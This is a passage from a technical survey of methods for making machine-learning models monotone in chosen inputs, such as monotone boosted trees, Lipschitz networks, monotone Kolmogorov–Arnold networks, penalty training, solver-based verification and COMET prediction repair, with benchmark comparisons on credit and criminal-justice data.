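which uses the full permitted slope on both sides of 1. Normalised ReLU networks can't do this, as the simpler case of $|x|$ with a limit of 1 per layer shows. The first layer can compute $0.5x$ and $-0.5x$, because the two weights have absolute values that sum to 1. ReLU then sets one of them to zero, and the next layer can recover only $0.5|x|$, which has half the slope.

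Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the numbers in each small group instead of setting any to zero. It turns $0.5x$ and $-0.5x$ into $-0.5|x|$ and $0.5|x|$, and output weights of −1 and 1 then give exactly $|x|$. Earlier work proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function within the Lipschitz bound, but only for a different weight normalisation. Nolte and colleagues have no such proof for the version that trained best, though they found no function it failed to approximate.

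### Splits and leaves

A decision tree uses yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above some threshold, to send each input to a leaf that stores the output. Boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the sum of the trees is monotone if every tree is. Monotone boosted trees are probably the most widely used monotone models, because popular libraries include them and one setting turns them on. In XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the setting (1, −1) makes the output rise with the first input and fall with the second. scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints* demonstrates the same option.

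The basic method works as follows for an input in which the output must rise.

1. When considering a split on that input, calculate the values of the two new leaves. If the side with lower inputs would get the higher value, reject the split.
2. After accepting a split on that input, take the midpoint of the two values. No later leaf on the low side may go above it, and no later leaf on the high side may go below it.
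3. Pass these limits down to every later split, whatever input it uses, and clip any leaf value that falls outside them.

This works because two applicants who differ only in income follow the same path until a split on income separates them. If none does, they reach the same leaf. After the split, the applicant with the lower income gets at most the midpoint and the other gets at least the midpoint.

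For example, a lender's tree might first split on income, with a value of 0.3 on the low side and 0.6 on the high side. The midpoint is 0.45. The tree then splits the low-income side by years at the current address, and the data suggest 0.1 for few years and 0.7 for many. Without a limit, someone who had lived at one address for many years would drop from 0.7 to 0.6 after a raise. Clipping the 0.7 gives a tree with three leaves:

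| | Few years at address | Many years at address |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| High income | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The limit of 0.45 is stricter than it has to be, since 0.6 would also have been safe. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, developed two looser methods for LightGBM, another popular library. Both use the actual values on the other side of a split instead of the midpoint, and update the limits as the tree grows. Their own example has the same numbers as the lender's tree, with one more split. Suppose the tree had first divided the high-income side by years at address, into 0.5 for few years and 0.8 for many. The three methods then treat the 0.7 leaf differently:

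| Method in LightGBM | Upper limit for low income, many years | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45, the midpoint | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.5, the lowest value on the high-income side | 0.5 |
| Advanced | 0.8, the value for high income and many years | 0.7 |

Only the advanced method detects that a raise would move these applicants to the 0.8 leaf and never to the 0.5 leaf. It must store separate limits for different parts of each leaf, and it took up to twice as long as the basic method.

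Auguste and colleagues tested the methods on 48,842 census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with constraints on age, education and weekly hours. Their best combination reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% when the model performed best. The difference may shrink because later trees can make up for some of the clipping. The best combination also discouraged splits on constrained inputs near the top of a tree, where they limit many later leaves. At one setting, the method ignores such splits at the first level, halves their estimated benefit at the second and reduces it by a quarter at the third.

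LightGBM's current documentation still lists the basic method as the default, although it warns that this method constrains predictions too much. It also describes linear trees, an option that removes the monotonicity guarantee. Each leaf of a linear tree contains a small linear model instead of a constant, and the library applies the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits those linear models. A user could set monotone constraints, turn on linear trees, and get a model that isn't monotone.

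XGBoost's faster tree-building methods consider fewer candidate splits, and monotonicity constraints can eliminate all of them, leaving trees unnecessarily shallow. The documentation suggests increasing the number of candidates. H2O accepts constraints only on numerical columns and for certain types of outcome, according to its *monotone_constraints* page. It can also check whether each parent node's prediction lies between those of its children, but does not do so by default.

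The output of a tree model stays flat over a range of inputs and then jumps. Nolte and colleagues found that boosted trees gave the monotone behaviour they needed for particle physics, but that the resulting jagged boundary could cause problems in later analysis.

### Splines and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. The calibrators in lattice models are splines with straight pieces, and they are monotone if their heights at the knots are in order. Cubic pieces make a smoother curve, but ordered heights no longer guarantee that it is monotone. Suppose a piece starts at height 0 with slope 0 and ends one unit later at height 1 with slope 6. The only cubic that fits is $4t^3-3t^2$, which dips to −0.25 halfway along. If we reduce the final slope to 3, the cubic becomes $t^3$, which never falls.

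A known rule prevents such dips. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the slopes at the two ends of a piece, each divided by the average slope between them. A rising piece is monotone if neither is negative and

$$\alpha^2+\beta^2\le9.$$

In the example, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta$ is 6 before the change and 3 after it. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so it also excludes some monotone curves.

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, puts a learned spline on every connection between units. Each unit then adds up the curves that reach it:

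$$z_j=\sum_i\varphi_{ij}(x_i).$$

People can plot the curves and inspect them one by one, which is much of the appeal. If every curve that depends on a constrained input is non-decreasing, the network is monotone, by the same argument as for non-negative weights. In *MonoKAN*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela built the first monotone version this way. After each training step, their software sets negative weights to zero, puts the heights in order and shrinks any slopes that break the rule. Each spline continues as a straight line beyond its last knot, so the guarantee covers every input. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025) uses these splines in models of stretchy materials, so the stored energy rises with strain.

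Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, remove the correction step. Their design, MKAN, uses B-splines, which are weighted sums of fixed bumps. The slope of a B-spline is a sum of the differences between neighbouring coefficients, with multipliers that are never negative. It is therefore enough to put the coefficients in order, much as with the values in a lattice. MKAN calculates them from unrestricted numbers $\omega_k$:

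$$\gamma_1=\omega_1,\qquad \gamma_k=\gamma_{k-1}+e^{\omega_k}.$$

For example, $\omega=(0.2,\,0,\,-1)$ gives the coefficients 0.2, 1.2 and about 1.57. Exponentials also keep the weights on the curves positive. Since any values of $\omega$ give an increasing curve, ordinary gradient descent can train the network, and a model saved at any point during training is monotone. A finished MonoKAN is also guaranteed to be monotone, provided that the correction runs after the last step.

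With exponentials, no curve can be exactly flat, small increments learn slowly for the same reason as small exponential weights, and very large values of $\omega$ can make the calculation unstable. The splines' bumps cover only a limited grid and fall to zero outside it, so an implementation must clip its inputs or extend the curves, as MonoKAN does. Krasnov and colleagues define each layer on the range from −1 to 1 and list the lack of an adaptive grid as a limitation. They leave partial monotonicity to future work, although the public data sets they use for comparison have constraints on only some of the inputs.

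Krasnov and colleagues also proved that if $N$ features separate a data set into ball-shaped groups, then at most $2N$ increasing features can separate it into the same groups. A feature here is a number that a network extracts from an input for later use. The proof splits each feature that isn't monotone into the difference of two increasing ones. For example, $x^2$ is $x^2+2x$ minus $2x$, and both of these increase between −1 and 1. The theorem bounds the number of features, not the number of units needed to compute them, so it doesn't conflict with the exponential lower bounds on the size of monotone networks.

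KANs are slow to train. Polo-Molina and colleagues cite measurements in which they took from 6.5 to more than 100 times as long as ordinary networks, although a newer implementation reduced this to 3.5 times. The monotonicity constraints themselves added very little training time.

### How much the designs differ in accuracy

Researchers often compare monotone models on the same public data sets. COMPAS contains 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The others involve loan defaults, the number of comments on blog posts and heart disease. Polo-Molina and colleagues also retrained the Lipschitz-plus-linear networks themselves, which gives two sets of results for that design:

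| Model | COMPAS accuracy | Loan accuracy | Blog error | Heart accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | 0.176 | – |
| Lipschitz plus line, Nolte and colleagues | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.155 | 89.6% |
| Lipschitz plus line, retrained | 68.7% | 65.3% | 0.158 | 81% |
| MonoKAN | 69.0% | 65.3% | 0.155 | 89% |
| MKAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 0.154 | 89.6% |

Retraining changed the accuracy on heart disease by more than eight percentage points, while the three network designs' best results are within one point of each other in every accuracy column. The table therefore gives little reason to choose one network over another. XGBoost performs worse than the networks on all three data sets where it appears, but both KAN papers give identical figures for it, so they appear to report the same measurement.

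The Lipschitz-plus-linear network for COMPAS had only 37 parameters, compared with 4,101 for MonoKAN. It still took longer to train in Polo-Molina and colleagues' tests, at 102 seconds compared with MonoKAN's 49. On the blog data, the Lipschitz-plus-linear network trained faster, taking 396 seconds compared with MonoKAN's 527.

### Rounding

Computers round the result of almost every operation. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order, so a calculation made up only of non-decreasing steps stays non-decreasing. Boosted trees with constant leaves only look up values and add them, so rounding does not break their monotonicity if the software always adds the trees in the same order.

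The Lipschitz design instead relies on a rising line to cancel a falling function. Where the two should cancel exactly, rounding can leave a tiny drop. The same can happen in a cubic spline, because the calculation adds rising and falling terms. These drops are usually too small to matter for a credit score, but a strict automated test that compares pairs of outputs would report them. Quadrature errors can be far larger.

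| Design | What it restricts | Cost | Exact in computer arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral of a positive network | Sign of the slope; one constrained input per integral | Often 20 to 100 evaluations of $g$ per output | No, because of integration error |
| Lipschitz network plus a line | Slope in constrained inputs, to between 0 and $2\lambda$ | Little more than an ordinary network of the same size | Up to rounding |
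| Boosted trees | Splits and leaf values | Almost none with the basic method; up to twice the training time with the advanced one | Yes, with constant leaves |
| MonoKAN | Weights, heights and slopes of the curves | Several times the training time of an ordinary network | Up to rounding |
| MKAN | Order of the coefficients; no exactly flat curves | Spline calculations, but no correction step | Up to rounding, within the grid |

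## Can an ordinary model be trained towards the property and then checked or repaired?

Lattices, sign-constrained networks and the other designs described so far set limits, before training starts, on what a model can compute. Engineers can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for violating the constraint, then either prove that the trained network never violates it or correct the network's outputs as it runs.

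### Penalising negative slopes

Training software already computes slopes, so a penalty can act on them directly instead of comparing pairs of inputs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, add this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\cdot\operatorname{average}_{x}\;\sum_{i\in S}\max\left(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of constrained inputs. At each training step they draw 1,024 new points at random from the whole input range, so the penalty also acts where there are no training examples.

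This version always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small positive constant $b$, presumably as a safety margin. Their printed formula, $\max(b,-\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, would not provide one, because it is constant for every slope above $-b$. For implementation, $\max(0,\,b-\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ is probably a better choice.

Other penalties have different flaws. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Akhil Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) applies its penalty only at the training points, and only when the slopes of all constrained inputs add up to a negative number. If the output rises at a rate of 3 in one constrained input and falls at a rate of 2 in another, the sum is positive and there is no penalty, although the model breaks the rule. *DIM* fits a straight line to the model's predictions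 and penalises any step smaller than the line's, so a curve that rises and then levels off is penalised even though it is monotone.

Akhil Gupta and colleagues measured how many violations remained after training a penalised network. For each record, they varied a constrained input across its range and checked whether the prediction ever fell. On census data about income, 85.6% of records passed, compared with 100% for a deep lattice network, but the penalised network trained in 338 seconds instead of 5,586. On airline data about sales of extras, 98.5% of records passed.

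The researchers see some of the remaining violations as an advantage, because education and income are only moderately correlated in the census data and the true relationship may not be monotone. That is a good argument if the rule is a guess about the data, but if it is a requirement for how people are scored, the model violates it for about one person in seven.

Even a penalty of zero would prove little, because the penalty is measured only at the sampled points. Thousands of samples leave few gaps when there is one input, but with many inputs a violation can occupy a tiny share of the space. Suppose a score with 13 inputs violates monotonicity only where every input lies in one particular tenth of its range, a region that makes up $10^{-13}$ of the input space. Ten thousand training steps with 1,024 uniformly sampled points each use about ten million points, so the chance that any of them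 lands in the region is about one in a million. Many real people could still be in that region, because people are not spread evenly over the input space.

Liu and colleagues expected this problem with their blog-post data, which has 276 inputs. They added a layer that condenses the unconstrained inputs into ten numbers, which leaves a much smaller space to sample.

### Four rising curves and a violation

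Checking a model by plotting its output against each constrained input can miss violations. Liu and colleagues showed this on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. Four of the 13 inputs count earlier convictions and juvenile offences, and the predicted risk of reoffending should never fall when one of these counts rises.

They trained a network with the penalty, picked one defendant and plotted the predicted risk against each of the four counts, with all other inputs fixed at that defendant's values. None of the four curves fell. But a search over combinations of the counts found an input that violated monotonicity. Its predicted risk was higher than the defendant's, although none of its four counts was higher and everything else was the same.

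A made-up example with two counts shows how this can happen:

| | No juvenile offences | Several juvenile offences |
|---|---|---|
| No adult convictions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Several adult convictions | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For a defendant in the bottom right cell, reducing either count alone lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.4, so both plots look right, but reducing both raises it to 0.6. The model breaks the rule for a single input, since the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as one count rises along the top row or down the left column. The defendant's plots don't show this because they cover only the bottom row and the right column.

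### Turning the check into an optimisation problem

To rule out every violation, Liu and colleagues compute the lowest slope anywhere in the input range. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_j),\qquad s_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j,$$

let $z_j$ be 1 if unit $j$ is on, meaning that $s_j$ is positive, and 0 if it is off. The slope in input $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j a_j\,w_{ji}\,z_j,$$

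so it depends only on which units are on. We can't choose the $z_j$ freely, because some combinations never occur for any input. If $s_j$ stays between a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $u_j$, two inequalities tie $z_j$ to $x$:

$$s_j\le u_j\,z_j,\qquad s_j\ge l_j\,(1-z_j),\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

For example, let $s=2x_1-x_2-0.5$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The highest value is 1.5, at (1,0), and the lowest is −1.5, at (0,1). The inequalities are

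$$2x_1-x_2-0.5\le1.5\,z,\qquad 2x_1-x_2-0.5\ge-1.5\,(1-z).$$

If $z=0$, the first inequality requires $s\le0$ and the second holds everywhere. If $z=1$, the second requires $s\ge0$ and the first holds everywhere. When $s=0$, the inequalities allow both values of $z$, which can make the check too strict but never too lenient.

Minimising the slope over $x$ and all the $z_j$ is a mixed-integer linear program. Its objective and constraints are linear, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum is at least zero for every constrained input, the network is monotone throughout the range. If the minimum for any of these inputs is negative, the solution gives a place to look for a counterexample.

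Suppose the unit from the example is part of this network:

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-0.5).$$

The first unit is on everywhere except at the corner (0,0) and contributes 3 to the slope in $x_1$. The second unit contributes −4 wherever it is on, so the lowest slope is −1. At $x_2=0$, raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.

If further training changes the −2 to −1.5, the lowest slope becomes 0 and the network passes. It still contains negative weights, so a design that allows only non-negative weights would have excluded it. The inequalities matter here too, because they rule out having the first unit off while the second is on, which would give a slope of −3 but happens nowhere in the square.

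A network with 100 units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations, too many to try one by one. Solvers avoid trying them all by using branch and bound. They first let every $z_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the true minimum. If that limit is at least zero, the proof is complete. If not, the solver fixes one $z_j$ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unit, as expected for a co-NP-complete problem.

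Liu and colleagues verified networks with 100 hidden units in less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. They considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 binary variables. Activations other than ReLU need even more variables, because the method has to bound their changing slope above and below with step functions.

### Deeper networks and a shortcut

With several hidden layers, the slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. A path contributes only if all its units are on, so its term contains a product such as $z_1z_2z_3$, which isn't linear. We can replace each product with a new binary variable, but three hidden layers of 20 units already have $20^3=8{,}000$ paths. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that solvers would fail on a network of this size even with an hour to run.

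Comparing outputs instead of slopes avoids the products. We describe the network twice, once for $x$ and once for $x'$, and ask the solver for a pair with $x\le x'$ and $f(x)>f(x')$, where the two inputs differ only in constrained entries. Each copy of a unit then needs a binary variable $z$ and a variable $y$ for its output:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge s,\qquad y\le u\,z,\qquad y\le s-l\,(1-z).$$

These inequalities force $y=0$ when $z=0$ and $y=s$ when $z=1$. The 60 units now need only 120 binary variables. However, the search has to cover pairs of points and can still take exponentially long. Some researchers design architectures that make such checks easier.

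As a shortcut, Liu and colleagues cut the network into blocks of two layers and verify each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network, but some monotone networks contain blocks that fail the check. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1, the first block computes $1-x$, and the second subtracts the result from 1. The whole network computes $x$, which is increasing, but both blocks fail because each is decreasing. A monotone network can also fail if one block has a dip that a later block flattens.

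To avoid such rejections, Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to every block during training. They also reserve half of the units at the end of each block for the unconstrained inputs, so that increasing one of those inputs can still raise or lower the output.

Checking one layer at a time would be simpler, but it would amount to requiring non-negative weights. Checking blocks of two layers allows some negative weights, and the trained networks had them. In one network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

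### Raising the penalty until the proof succeeds

The complete training procedure combines the penalty with the check:

1. Train the network with $\lambda=1$.
2. Verify every block.
3. If all blocks pass, stop. Otherwise, multiply $\lambda$ by 10 and train again.

The penalty makes a proof more likely, but only the check provides a guarantee. The procedure can still produce a useless network, because a constant function also passes the check. When Akhil Gupta and colleagues let their penalty dominate the training loss, the predictions became flat.

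In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the procedure produced useful networks. The table compares them with networks of the same structure that had non-negative weights, averaged over three training runs:

| Data | Constrained inputs | Penalty and check | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 4 of 13 | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Blog comments, error | 8 of 276 | 0.158 | 0.168 |
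| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 2, plus an image | 66.3% | 64.7% |

The improvement on the blog data is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.001. The X-ray results varied by one percentage point or more between runs, so that difference is less certain. The network with non-negative weights was also a weak baseline, because such weights force a ReLU network to be convex in its constrained inputs. Later, more flexible monotone designs reached similar accuracy to the verified networks on the COMPAS and loan data.

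### Repairing each prediction

A network that fails the check doesn't have to be retrained. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020) introduced COMET, a tool that can leave the network unchanged and correct each output at prediction time.

Suppose a network predicts prices of 10, 15 and 13 for houses that differ only in the number of rooms. COMET can correct these predictions in two ways. The upper envelope replaces each prediction with the highest prediction for any house with the same number of rooms or fewer. The lower envelope replaces each prediction with the lowest prediction for any house with the same number of rooms or more.

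| Rooms | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Upper envelope | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Lower envelope | 10 | 13 | 13 |

In general, the upper envelope is

$$f^{u}(x)=\max\{\,f(x'):\;x'_i\le x_i\text{ for } i\in S,\;\;x'_k=x_k\text{ for } k\notin S\,\}.$$

Sivaraman and colleagues proved that, for any $f$, this function is monotone in the constrained inputs. Raising a constrained input can only add points to the set, so the maximum can't decrease. The lower envelope is monotone by the same argument with a minimum.

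When several inputs are constrained, COMET has to vary them all at once. In the table of convictions and juvenile offences, searching along one input at a time would raise both 0.4s to 0.6 but leave the 0.5 in the bottom right cell unchanged, because both its neighbours were originally 0.4. The 0.5 would then be below its neighbours, which is a new violation. A joint search finds the 0.6 in the opposite corner and raises the bottom right cell as well.

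The upper envelope never lowers anyone's score, and the lower envelope never raises it. Sivaraman and colleagues used whichever fitted the training data better, but a lender or a court might have other reasons to prefer one of them.

One test of COMET used Auto MPG, a data set for predicting a car's miles per gallon. The prediction should fall as weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises. The best ordinary network found had counterexamples to this rule for up to half of the cars, and the share reached 98% on other data sets. Correcting the predictions had little effect on accuracy. The test error on Auto MPG was 9.33 before the correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on the constraints, while the variation between data splits was about 3. On heart disease data, accuracy stayed at 85%.

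Each correction requires a solver to find the exact maximum, which took a few seconds on these networks. The search is relatively easy because one of the two points is given and only the constrained inputs of the other can change. Searching all pairs of points for the worst violation took 48.29 minutes, even with one constrained input. The time per correction also grew with network size, and the largest network tested had only three layers of 128 units.

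A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a loan application, but not for a service that ranks videos. The theorem also assumes that the solver always finds the true maximum. If it runs out of time and returns a lower value, the corrected predictions can violate monotonicity.

COMET can also use counterexamples during training. For each training example, it finds the worst violations above and below and adds them to the training data. The correct labels for these counterexamples are unknown, so COMET assigns them. For numerical predictions, it labels the example and its counterexamples with the average of the model's current predictions for them. For categories, it gives the counterexamples the example's label.

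This retraining reduced the number of counterexamples in the test data by 62% on average. It also reduced the error on Boston house prices from 14.37 to 11.66 when crime rate was the constrained input. Some violations remained, so Sivaraman and colleagues still needed the envelope to guarantee monotonicity.

### Testing a model from outside

Verification and COMET require access to the network's weights, but an auditor or a customer may only be able to send inputs and see the predictions. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) developed a way to search for violations under these conditions.

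The simplest approach is to draw random pairs of inputs in which one is at least as high as the other in the constrained inputs and equal elsewhere, then compare the predictions. An adaptive version picks each new pair to be as different as possible from the earlier ones, which spreads the tests more evenly. Sharma and Wehrheim's own method uses a decision tree as a stand-in for the hidden model:

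1. Send random inputs to the model and train a decision tree on its answers.
2. Translate the tree into logical formulas and ask a solver for pairs of inputs where the tree violates monotonicity.
3. Try these pairs on the real model. If one of them violates the rule there too, the search has succeeded.
4. If none does, add the model's answers to the training data, train a better tree and repeat.

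They illustrate the second step with a tree that decides how large a loan a bank customer can get, based on income and how long the customer's current contract has run. The tree fits all five customers in its training data, and among those customers a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. Yet the solver finds that, at an income of 30,000 dollars, the loan drops from high to medium when the contract length goes from 9 to 10.

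In tests on 90 models, this method found violations more effectively than random or adaptive testing. A violation confirmed on the real model proves that the model is not monotone, and anyone can check it by sending the same two inputs. A failed search does not prove that the model is monotone, even if the solver proves that the tree is, because the tree only approximates the model.

Random testing can support a statistical claim. If 3,000 independent random pairs show no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such pairs violate the rule. A service that compares a million pairs a day could still produce up to about 1,000 violations daily. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs chosen by someone deliberately searching for a weakness. The calculation is invalid if the tester chose pairs adaptively, because those pairs are not independent.

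### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The limits that Liu, Sivaraman and their colleagues ran into in 2020 are out of date. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares neural network verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems.

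α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The best verifiers still use branch and bound, but they compute lower bounds faster. They bound each unit's value from above and below, layer by layer, and enclose each ReLU that could be either on or off between straight lines. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

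These four sets of problems involve either monotonicity or the largest network in the competition:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | Monotonicity | Counterexamples for all 50 |
| Collins RUL | 60,000 to 262,000 | Several, including monotonicity near a given point | 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples for 62 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | Limits on error, and monotonicity | Proofs for all 194 |
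| VGG16 | 138 million | Same image label after changes to pixels | Proofs for all 18 |

Each of the 18 VGG16 problems concerns a single image and limited changes to its pixels. In such a small region, many units stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few cases to separate. A proof of monotonicity over the whole input range has to deal with every unit that can switch within it, so the VGG16 result does not mean that a tool could prove a network of that size monotone.

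ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden units, advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Four tools found violations in all 50 monotonicity problems, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. These results show that the tools are good at finding violations, but not how well they can prove that there are none.

The NN4Sys set is better evidence of that. Some of its networks estimate how many records a database query will return, and a larger input should give a larger estimate. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the set, but the published totals don't separate the monotonicity problems from the others, so they don't show how large a network the tools can prove monotone.

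A new version of the competition's file format, introduced in 2026, makes such problems easier to state. The previous version could not describe a property that involves running the same network twice, as comparing $f(x)$ with $f(x')$ requires. The ACAS Xu monotonicity problems exist only in the new version.

Many problems are still too hard. One 2026 set had 60 problems about image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their input. Many of the problems were chosen because they had taken a long time to verify. The winner solved 38 of the 60.

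Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, the judges marked 94 results from NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The judges can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 problems about small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This may be a real advance, but false proofs could easily go unnoticed there because the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring every tool to output its proofs. A separate, simpler program could then check them.

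## Is it better to build the property in or to check it afterwards?

If a team knows before training that a model must be monotone, it is usually better to build the property in. On shared benchmark data sets, built-in designs predict at least as well as networks checked after training, and they need no solver. Checking is more useful when the model already exists or the rule may change. The two approaches also combine well, because a network with monotone parts can take much less computation to check.

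### Accuracy on five shared data sets

The table combines results from Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), Sartor and colleagues (2025) and Krasnov and colleagues (2026). The methods in the first two rows check or correct an ordinary network, and the rest are monotone by construction. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

| Model | Results from | COMPAS accuracy | Loan accuracy | Blog error | Auto MPG error | Heart accuracy |
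|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and check | 2023 | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.158 ± 0.001 | – | – |
| COMET | 2023 | – | – | – | 8.81 ± 1.81 | 86 ± 3% |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 2023 | 67.3 ± 0.9% | 65.1 ± 0.1% | 0.168 ± 0.001 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 2025 | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1% |
| Deep lattice network | 2023 | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2% |
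| Three activations | 2023 | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 65.3 ± 0.01% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0% |
| Activation switch | 2025 | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1% |
| MKAN | 2026 | 69.6% | 65.5% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 6.7 ± 4.2 | 89.6% |

The table leaves out the spreads for MKAN's accuracy because Krasnov and colleagues warn that they come from too few runs to be reliable.

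The best built-in network beats the checked one by 0.8 percentage points on COMPAS, 0.3 points on loan defaults and about 6% on blog error, all larger than the spread between runs. On Auto MPG, the activation switch improves on COMET by 1.47, which is less than COMET's own spread of 1.81, and MKAN's result is almost uninformative because its spread is 4.2. The gap on heart disease looks large but is uncertain, because retraining alone changed the result of one other design by more than eight points.

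The spread between runs also understates the uncertainty. On COMPAS, every model used the same training and test split, so the spread reflects random differences in training but not which defendants ended up in the test set. With 6,172 defendants in total, an accuracy of 69% would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points even if all of them were test cases. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, since the models mostly make the same mistakes, but none of the three papers reports such a comparison for these data.

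None of them retuned the checked networks either. Runje and Shankaranarayana took those networks' figures from the original papers, but searched automatically for the best settings for their own model. They then trained it ten times and averaged the best five results. If the ten results followed a bell curve, this would improve the average by about 0.7 standard deviations and shrink the reported spread by roughly 40%. Sartor and colleagues gave their own model less of an advantage, reusing settings similar to Runje and Shankaranarayana's and doing a small search only for the blog data.

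The two rows for non-negative weights show that a weak baseline can reverse the ranking. The choice of activation changed the result more than the choice between building the property in and checking it afterwards. With ReLU, the simplest built-in design is 1.5 points worse than the checked network on COMPAS, but with sigmoids it is half a point better. Switching to sigmoids also lowers its blog error from 0.168 to 0.154.

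*Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) compares built-in designs with penalties under the same conditions in a simulation. The task is to estimate quantiles, which must rise with the quantile level. Averaged over five levels, the error was 0.126 for Runje and Shankaranarayana's built-in network and 0.129 for the better of two penalty methods, a difference well within the confidence intervals. The error was 0.164 for a smooth min-max network, which is also monotonic by design, and 0.169 for the other penalty method. Neither approach was consistently more accurate in this experiment, but only the built-in networks guarantee monotonicity.

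The paper's own model, also monotone by construction, did best with 0.084. To predict whether something happens, it draws random thresholds and calculates the probability that every constrained input exceeds its threshold. The thresholds don't depend on the constrained inputs, so raising any of them cannot lower the probability. The result comes from a single simulation by the method's developers, but it suggests that built-in designs can still be improved.

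### Does a smaller set of functions hurt accuracy?

A common objection to built-in constraints is that they shrink the set of functions a model can represent, so its best fit to the training data can't be better than it would be without them. If the true relationship is not monotone, no amount of data will correct the error that a monotonicity constraint introduces.

However, much of this objection also applies to checking. A network that passes the check is monotone too, so both approaches exclude every non-monotone function. Building the property in has an extra disadvantage only if the design can't represent, or can't easily learn, some of the monotone functions that an ordinary network could. This disadvantage is large for ReLU networks with non-negative weights. For designs that can approximate every monotone function, it mainly concerns network size and ease of training.

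Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much the constraint itself reduces predictive performance. He trained boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) with and without constraints on five public credit data sets. Both versions used the same data splits and searched the same range of settings, which makes this a fairer comparison than the benchmark table. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random borrower who defaults a higher risk than a random borrower who repays.

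The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%. A 2.9% reduction would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.777. On large data sets the loss was typically below 0.2%. Losses of 2% to 3% occurred on smaller data sets with many constrained inputs. Koklev constrained an input only where the economic reasoning was clear, and he looked at the training data before deciding. A rule imposed for fairness, against the pattern in the data, could reduce AUC more.

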